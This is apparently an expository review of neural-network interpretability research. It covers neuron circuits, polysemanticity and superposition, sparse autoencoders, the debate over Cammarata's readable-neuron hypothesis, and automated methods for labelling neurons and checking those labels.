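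With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features. That is a tiny share of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, even though the count treats the same neuron at two tokens as two units. But the attention blocks kept working throughout, so the 200 neurons don't perform the task by themselves.

The switch changed only how the researchers chose the units, since they always tested the circuits on the original model. A poor selection method can therefore make a basis look less sparse than it is. RelP helped the features much less, improving the results slightly for those trained on MLP outputs and not at all for those trained on the residual stream.

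Using activations instead of outputs also made circuits about 100 times smaller in Gemma-2-2B and much smaller in Gemma-2-9B. In both models, activations came close to the sparse autoencoder features. Neurons also have the practical advantage of being part of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to be trained and only approximates the activations.

#### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons on the Dallas question. The researchers chose 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

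Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had found the same six categories in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons. To test each group's effect, Arora and colleagues multiplied its activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

One neuron in layer 23 has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Scaling its activation alone was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, in most of the 50 questions.

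This is good evidence that single neurons can carry out a recognisable step, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the researchers selected 23 of the 257 neurons for their clear descriptions. Even those don't always fit their group, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

The neurons for subject–verb agreement are also mixed. One activates positively on plural nouns in several languages, as expected from its role. Another activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A circuit can need few neurons even if some of them respond to several things.

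### Limits of template tasks

Sentences built from a template make circuits easier to find. "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars" differ only in the number of the subject, so most neurons have similar activations on both and get low scores. Averaging activations over such sentences also preserves what the sentences have in common. If a neuron signals in every sentence that a verb comes next, replacing its activation with the average changes almost nothing, so it can be left out of the circuit even though the model depends on it.

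Arora and colleagues addressed part of this problem by repeating the search without the counterpart sentences. They also tried setting ablated neurons to zero instead of their average. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits. But the sentences came from the same templates, and the questions about capitals also all have the same form. Ordinary text mixes many tasks, and a circuit for all of them could be far larger.

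The circuits are also more complex than one would expect from the number of neurons. The researchers needed about 100,000 of the connections among the top 1,000 neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Finally, m compares only two words, so a circuit that ranks "have" above "has" by the right amount gets a perfect faithfulness score even if it would make the model continue the sentence with an unrelated word.

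## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. When a polysemantic neuron's cell is bright, the heatmap doesn't show which kind of input caused it.

The standard example comes from InceptionV1, a Google image network from 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described unit 55 of a late layer, 4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. (The unit is a convolutional channel, but most work on this network calls its channels neurons.) The pictures they generated to activate the neuron strongly showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no obvious common feature. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that the neuron came to respond to two unrelated features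 by accident.

Olah and colleagues also described a circuit in which such mixing seemed useful. A neuron that detected cars connected strongly to several neurons in the next layer that mostly responded to dogs. The researchers suggested that storing "car" across dog neurons saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They called this superposition.

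### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* turned the idea into a small network that anyone can analyse. Its input x is a list of features, and a matrix W squeezes them into a shorter list h = Wx. The network then tries to rebuild the input from h:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training makes x′ as close to x as possible. Each feature's column in W is its direction in the shorter list. The entry of WᵀW for two features measures how much their directions overlap.

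With five features and two dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. They can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and the other pairs overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. Suppose features are either on (1) or off (0) and only the first is on. Before the bias and ReLU, the output is

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

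ReLU removes the negative entries. A bias of −0.31 removes the two false positives, but it also lowers the correct entry to 0.69. Lengthening every direction by about 20% and changing the bias to −0.45 makes the output exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Two numbers can therefore represent five features if only one is on at a time.

The scheme gives wrong values when two features are on together. If they are neighbours, both come out as 1.45 instead of 1. If they are features 1 and 3, both come out as 0, and feature 2, which was off, comes out as 0.45.

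Whether the pentagon is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features coincide. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each, which reproduces them perfectly, and always output the average value for the other three. If each feature is on independently with the same probability, the expected squared errors, added up over all five features, are:

| Chance that each feature is on | Two features kept | Five features in a pentagon |
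| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |

Training produced the same pattern. When all five features were usually active, the toy network kept only the two most important. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

In this version, ReLU acts on the five outputs but not on the two numbers in h. Rotating the pentagon wouldn't change the outputs, so h resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. The paper also describes a version with ReLU on h. In that version, each neuron represented one feature when features were common, and some neurons became polysemantic when features were rare. Superposition in neurons is therefore possible, but a toy network can't show how common it is in real models.

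### Mixed neurons without a shortage

A neuron can also become polysemantic by chance. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), Lecomte and colleagues trained small networks that had more than enough neurons for every feature. Each feature started with small random weights to all the neurons. Training penalized the weights, and usually only the neuron with the largest starting weight for a feature continued to represent it. Sometimes the same neuron had the largest starting weight for two features, and training didn't always separate them.

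If 20 features were each assigned to one of 128 neurons at random, the chance that at least two would share a neuron is 79%, even though there are six neurons for every feature. Accidental sharing and superposition make different predictions about wide layers. Superposition has no purpose once neurons outnumber features, but accidental sharing only becomes gradually rarer. Doubling the width halves the expected number of feature pairs that share a neuron.

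Mixed neurons can also arise when features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents one feature as (0.71, 0.71) and another as (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds equally to both, although the layer has as many neurons as features and the two directions are orthogonal. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this case and two others. In one, the network stores features nonlinearly, and in the other, it builds representations by composition without separate features. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition. A group of mixed neurons that together represent something precisely would be better evidence.

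### What sparse probes found

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for such groups. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether the input has some feature, and let each probe use only k neurons. If a feature has its own neuron, a probe with k = 1 should do about as well as one with many neurons. The researchers tested over 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

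In the middle layers, some features, such as whether a text is in French, seemed to have a dedicated neuron. In early layers, features such as the phrase "social security" needed several neurons. Each of these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases, but together they picked out the right one. For example, if three neurons each fire on 5% of other phrases, independently of one another, all three fire on only about one other phrase in 8,000.

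Superposition predicts this pattern, which remains some of the best evidence for superposition in language models. As with the sentiment classifiers, though, the model may not use the combination that a probe finds.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer's features are in superposition, a researcher has to find their directions before interpreting them. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the directions from a large collection of activation vectors. It takes an activation vector a and computes

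f = ReLU(Ea + c)

â = Df + d

Here f is a list of feature activations, usually much longer than a. Each column of D is one learned direction, typically of length 1, and â is the rebuilt activation vector. Training minimises

|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is a penalty that pushes most features to zero on any one input, and λ sets its strength.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One of the researchers rated learned features and neurons from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The score measured how clear an explanation was and how well it fitted the unit's activations and effect on the output. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Cammarata explains that a score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what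 the neuron did.

The gap is too large to be explained by subjective judgment, but the model was tiny. Its MLP block had a single layer of 512 neurons for all its work, so the shortage of neurons was extreme.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extended the comparison to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers picked 100 features and 100 neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus described each one, then used the description to predict its activations on new text. The predictions were clearly better for the features. Most of the features tested also weren't just copies of single neurons, since for 82% of them, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

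Both comparisons favour sparse autoencoders in one respect, because the penalty trains features to be active rarely, and a unit active on a few similar inputs is easier to describe than one active on many. If Sonnet's neurons are gated, a single description would also have to cover both positive and negative activations, which Cammarata treats as having separate functions.

### What sparse autoencoders get wrong

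The penalty makes the autoencoder consistently underestimate features. If one feature should have the value v and no other feature is involved, minimising (v − f)² + λf gives f = v − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations instead of penalising all of them.

The penalty can also leave gaps in what a feature detects, a problem researchers call absorption. Suppose "state" and "Texas" are directions at right angles, and both have the value 1 whenever a text mentions Texas. Using a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "Texas" feature that includes "state", while the general "state" feature does not activate on Texas. Someone who used the general feature to find mentions of states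 would miss Texas.

Rebuilt activations also lose information that the model needs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often made the damage look small by reporting the change in loss (prediction error) on a linear scale. Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the loss takes far more training when it is already low. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list reconstruction error among several unsolved problems with the method, along with the cost of using it on large models.

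Evidence is mixed on whether autoencoder features are monosemantic. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared how activations are distributed across concepts. They found that autoencoder features separate concepts better than a model's own neurons, but that making the features sparser didn't always help. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that autoencoders consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity because networks also store information about how features combine.

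Researchers also disagree about how useful the features are for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. According to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), the *AxBench* paper found that even simple methods beat sparse autoencoders, but a later paper argued in response that autoencoders can outperform those methods.

More basically, what they look for may not exist. The post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* accepts that models represent many concepts as directions, but questions whether everything in a network breaks down into such directions, each understandable in isolation. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives an experimental reason for caution. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. If a vector's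 direction stood for one concept and its length for that concept's intensity, applying the vector more strongly should only have strengthened the same effect.

Hewitt's result also matters for neurons, since each neuron adds a fixed output vector at varying strength. A strong activation could in principle have a different kind of effect on later layers than a weak one. But Hewitt optimised the vector to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary neurons' output vectors do the same.

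Despite these faults, learned features remain more popular than neurons. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap wrote that most interpretability tools use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words, and few use neurons.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that the field had moved away from studying neurons for a bad reason. Cammarata proposed, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition and that a network's own neurons are readable enough to study directly.

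#### The classic examples again

InceptionV1's training data contains many cats and dogs, so a program that searches for the picture that most activates a neuron tends to add fur and whiskers, whatever the neuron detects. The generated pictures that made the cat and car neuron famous had this flaw. Cammarata used a method that keeps the generated pictures closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and examined both what activated it and what suppressed it.

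The results described in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) suggest that the neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats activate it too, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so this suppression shows up only in the pre-activation. The foxes and fireboats are the most important evidence here because they played no part in the original puzzle, whereas a link between only cats and cars could be invented after the fact.

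The "dog neurons" in the car circuit detect objects that face the camera and have left-right symmetry. Many dog photographs fit that description, and so do cars seen from the front. According to 高, the car signal passes through these neurons and then splits between the circuits that recognise cars and those that recognise dogs.

Cammarata adds that if the network had stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from that combination, but Cammarata found none that does. Cammarata also says that this was the only such circuit *Zoom In* showed, and knows of no other published example.

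#### Retraining InceptionV1

Very few neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames on faults in the architecture. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with changes that researchers have since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, whereas superposition predicts that they would respond to more unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

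高 describes another experiment, which cut an early layer called 3b from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so all the information had to pass through those ten neurons. All ten were readable. For example, one "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

This second test is weaker than it looks because the toy model predicts superposition only for features that are rarely active together, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. A network should drop or merge features that are often active together, even if the superposition hypothesis is correct. The comparison of networks of different sizes is a better test because particular kinds of car are rare.

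#### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Cammarata attributes this to recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and, during training, adds others related to those it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 describes an image neuron that first responded to fields of yellow rapeseed flowers, later also to yellow objects, round objects and dogs in such fields, and eventually to broccoli.

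A person who saw only the dogs and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic, because the connection between them appears only in snapshots from training. Cammarata followed some of the hardest neurons to interpret while retraining the original InceptionV1, and found that they too had expanded step by step to respond to similar things.

Even if this is right, the neuron's bright cell in a heatmap remains ambiguous. A viewer who knows how the neuron came to respond to both dogs and broccoli still can't tell from the cell which of them is in the photograph. The explanation would make the neuron easier to understand, though, because a chain of related patterns is easier to learn than an arbitrary list.

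#### The 90% estimate

For language models, Cammarata gives figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with gated neurons:

| What a pole responds to | Share of poles |
| --- | --- |
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with one clear function at each pole can still have two unrelated functions. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so even 2–4% of poles is between 65,000 and 130,000 that nobody yet understands.

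The figure also depends on how many weak activations count. One neuron's strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines, so under a looser threshold the neuron responds to several related things rather than one. It also matters whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata advises against relying on any single score and says the essay includes one mainly because early readers wanted a rough number.

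The measuring tool caused some of the apparent exceptions. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things because it was often active just before the word "boat", and the tool looked only at earlier words. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the strong activations didn't look like arbitrary mixtures.

An earlier automated project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. It used a different model and a different standard, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure how much neurons have changed.

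### Superposition in the residual stream only

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not among its MLP neurons. The claim concerns networks at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity wouldn't need to compress anything.

The residual stream certainly has more need than an MLP block to represent several things with the same entries. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, and they all write to the same 4,096 entries, or 112 neurons per entry. Within one MLP block, by contrast, the 14,336 neurons outnumber the entries they read.

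Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their overlaps with one feature add up to a random error of about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16. For 1,000 active features, the error is about 0.5, half as large as the signal. A neuron can remove small errors with a negative bias, as in the pentagon. But if neurons also shared their activations among unrelated features, their outputs would contain new errors, which later layers would also have to correct. Linsefors thinks this would probably not be worth it.

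VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents, found fewer active subcomponents in MLP blocks than there are neurons. If neurons shared many unrelated computations, we would expect more subcomponents than neurons. But the count could also be low because VPD missed rare computations.

#### More facts than neurons

Language models know far more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MLP block that stores F facts with a number of weights proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. One MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B has 176 million weights. If it only stored facts, and did so at this rate with a constant of proportionality of 1 and base-2 logarithms, it could hold about 7.7 million facts, or more than 500 per neuron.

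This rules out a separate neuron for every fact, but it doesn't mean that neurons must respond to unrelated things. A neuron for Texas can help recall thousands of facts about Texas, just as one letter helps spell thousands of words. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

Neurons can be readable even if the connections between them are hard to follow. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how two units that never work together can still appear strongly connected, because both use the same crowded residual stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the calculated connections linked features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues also assume that neurons are polysemantic, but the interference they describe would remain even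 if every neuron responded to only one thing.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several researchers were sceptical of Cammarata's essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that people still understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

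Hilton's objection and the 90% figure could both be right. By analogy, a list of every employee's job title wouldn't explain how a company makes decisions. None of these responses explains the V-shape result or the retrained networks differently, so the disagreement is partly about how much those results matter for large models.

Superposition and recursive generalization do make different predictions:

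| Question | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which things share a neuron? | Things that rarely occur together | Things linked by small steps |
| What happens in a smaller network? | More unrelated mixtures | Broader categories |
| How does a new response appear in training? | It needs no link to earlier ones | It grows out of an earlier one |
| What does a shared neuron add to the output? | Parts of several unrelated concepts at once | Mostly one concept or related ones |

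The InceptionV1 experiments favour recursive generalization on the second and third questions, but only for an image network. On the last question, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in language models contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. That is hard to explain if most neurons are in superposition. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron used for two unrelated concepts would add some of both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part.

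Recursive generalization explains the "social security" neurons less well. It could explain why each of them responds to many phrases, if those phrases turned out to be related, but it gives no particular reason why several imprecise neurons should combine into a precise detector. Any distributed code can do that, though, with or without superposition. Settling this case would require tracing how those neurons developed and checking whether later layers use the combination.

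The first question is the hardest to answer fairly, because people can find some link between almost any two things, such as a shared color, shape or location. As a blinded control, researchers could mix the top inputs of two randomly chosen neurons, present them as if they came from one neuron, and count how often people find a connection. If people find connections in these mixtures as often as in the top inputs of a single neuron, the connections mean little.

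A researcher could avoid human judgement by taking each neuron that responds to several things and comparing how often those things appear in the same document with how often random pairs do. Superposition works best for things that rarely appear in the same text, while the *Titanic* and steam engines probably appear together more often than by chance.

The 90% estimate also needs a test by people outside Goodfire. Tigges and colleagues followed the essay by measuring how sparse and describable neurons are, and inneratom-ai, who disputed how far the sparsity results extend to other models, has announced a labelling study to check the 90% figure.

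## Naming a neuron from the inputs that activate it

People usually name a neuron after the inputs that activate it most. If the cell for neuron 9,000 is bright in a heatmap of a Llama-3.1-8B block, a researcher runs a large collection of texts through the model, sorts them by the neuron's activation and reads the top ten or twenty. If most of those texts mention ferries, the researcher calls it "the ferry neuron".

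Each step can go wrong. The collection may leave out other things the neuron responds to. The top texts are also a small part of what activates it. If a neuron fires on 2% of 50,000 texts, the top 20 are drawn from 1,000. AlexNet's neuron 1199 looked like a butterfly detector when judged only by its top inputs. People can also find a theme in almost any group of texts.

### One unit, three labels

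*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit whose apparent meaning depended on the dataset. The unit was entry 221 of the vector that the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google, outputs for a marker at the start of each sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that gave this unit its highest values were about what songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

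To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They showed annotators ten sentences at a time and asked whether they shared a pattern. Two annotators judged each set, without knowing whether its sentences were the ten with the highest activations or ten chosen at random.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets judged | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
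| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest for one entry | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found patterns less often in random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining them. But single entries did no better than random directions, and entries averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. The first is that BERT, like the image networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested, places similar inputs close together, so any direction's top ten tend to look alike. A few unusual sentences also appear again and again. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 entries, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. (The effect remained when the researchers removed them.)

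The second reason is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. Merging the collections doesn't solve this. When the researchers compared the ten highest values from two collections, all ten from one were higher than all ten from the other in 62% of cases. In those cases, a merged top ten would have come entirely from one collection and hidden the pattern in the other.

The third reason is the annotators, who differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

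Some entries did have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by an entry's value and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within one collection, 23–30% of entry-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only about 1.6% showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections, although chance alone would produce almost none.

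The result shows that reading the top ten inputs can produce a convincing label for a direction chosen at random. It doesn't show that MLP neurons are no better than random directions, because the entries studied aren't neurons in an MLP block and no nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis.

### Pictures made to excite a neuron

Feature visualisation avoids the choice of dataset by creating an input instead of searching for one. For an image network, the program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the neuron's activation h:

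new pixel = old pixel + step size × (rate at which h rises with that pixel)

After many steps, the noise turns into a picture that activates the neuron strongly, often more than any photograph does. This method produced the cat and car pictures for InceptionV1.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such pictures can have nothing to do with how a neuron responds to photographs. They built a unit A that responds to photographs of feathers but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. It combines an existing feather unit F, an existing doughnut unit D, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures:

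B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a very large number. On a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero, A equals D, and the program improves the picture only for the doughnut unit. When the researchers gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 a false visualisation in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer look nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

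Such circuits have to be built deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They chose the output units because the correct label for each is known. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as cat photographs do. They scored this similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The visualisations scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the network, which means their activations were about as unlike those of photographs of the same class as the activations of photographs from other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

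They also proved that, even for fairly simple functions, a neuron's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them don't determine its response to other images. Two neurons can have the same extremes, produced by the same images, while one is almost fully active on every other image and the other is almost inactive. The theorem doesn't show that visualisations of trained neurons usually mislead, and the test on InceptionV1 covered only output units.

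Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest a label but not to confirm one. Cammarata's reanalysis of the cat and car neuron fits that advice, because the V-shape explanation is based on photographs of foxes and fireboats as well as visualisations.

### Explain, simulate and score

Reading top texts by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. According to course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the method has three steps:

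1. GPT-4 reads the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activate the neuron most, with the activation at each token, and writes a short label.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 reads only the label and some texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If s is a predicted activation, a is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages over all tokens, then

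score = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the neuron scores about 0. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. If the label leads GPT-4 to predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the score is 0.97. If the label is too broad and GPT-4 predicts 0, 10, 10, 0 and 0, the score is 0.53.

The researchers also defined a score based on the model's output. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones, measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed, and compared this with the change from using the neuron's average:

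ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the average)

This score is expensive to compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

The labels' average correlation was 0.151, and the researchers write in OpenAI's announcement of the same title that the vast majority of their labels score poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons weren't very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its labels, but they fell sharply for larger subject models.

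A label may score low because the neuron has no short description, because GPT-4 missed a good one, or because the second copy predicted badly from a good label. Human-written labels scored higher than GPT-4's, so at least some of the low scores came from GPT-4's labelling.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that would be easier to label. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to better fit the predicted activations, and repeated. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. This comparison favors the directions, because the procedure adjusted them to raise this score and left the neurons unchanged.

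### Testing the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 labels chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 (0.6% of the total) that scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also collected sentences in which the neuron was active and checked whether the words that activated it fit the label.

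The neurons activated on 64% of the words that fit their labels, but only 50% of the words that activated them fit the labels. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of standard usage. The average F1 was 0.56. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

This test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had written the labels to describe strong activations. But it shows that a correlation of 0.8 doesn't justify reading a label literally.

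The high scores came from the choice of test texts. Each neuron's label was scored on ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of detecting the mistake is about 0.5%, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. The research group EleutherAI notes that this kind of scoring favours labels that are too broad, such as "the word *stop*" for a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

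Huang and colleagues also used a classifier that combined 16 neurons to predict whether a word fit a label. The average F1 was 0.73 with the neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to that label and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from the same layer, so choosing neurons by their labels helped only slightly. In a separate test of the model's behaviour, changing neurons chosen by their labels usually had about as much effect as changing random ones.

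Labels can also be too vague to test. More than 30% of those by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" doesn't make clear whether activation on "1995" counts as a mistake. Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a formal language instead, such as a programming language.

### Better descriptions for a larger model

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons are gated, so the researchers wrote separate labels for positive and negative activations. The texts came from a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web pages. The researchers used one part of the texts to write labels, a second to choose among them and a third for final tests.

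The main improvement was to write 25 labels for each sign and keep the best. A smaller model, trained to predict activations from labels, scored each candidate on 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones. The candidates could differ enormously. For the positive activations of neuron 8,883 in the last layer, five sampled labels included these:

| Label | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
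| Specific capitalised letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

The texts behind these labels were in English, Russian and Italian and covered unrelated subjects. Someone looking for a shared subject could easily have called the neuron polysemantic, although a simple spelling pattern predicts its activations well.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's labels scored 0.55. With a different prediction model that hadn't been trained for the task, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic labels still scored higher, but the scores depend on which model makes the predictions, so 0.61 can't be compared directly with the earlier average of 0.151. The expert, who was one of the researchers, tried only about three labels per neuron. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

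Choi and colleagues warn that their prediction model might give labels high scores for reasons people wouldn't understand. They also mainly used the strongest activations to write and test the labels, but sometimes found that weaker activations were the ones that mattered for a model's behaviour. Some "bible" neurons, for example, were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

### Recent tests beyond the top activations

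Later work tries to cover more of a neuron's activity. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reviews labelling methods for image networks that describe separate ranges of activation or allow mixtures such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It also proposes paying people to test labels on a range of inputs, not only those that activate the neuron most strongly. In the final version, three people rate 180 inputs for each neuron, for about $2.20 per label, and the researchers still expected an error of about 20–25% in the measured correlation. At that price, checking one label for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would cost about a million dollars.

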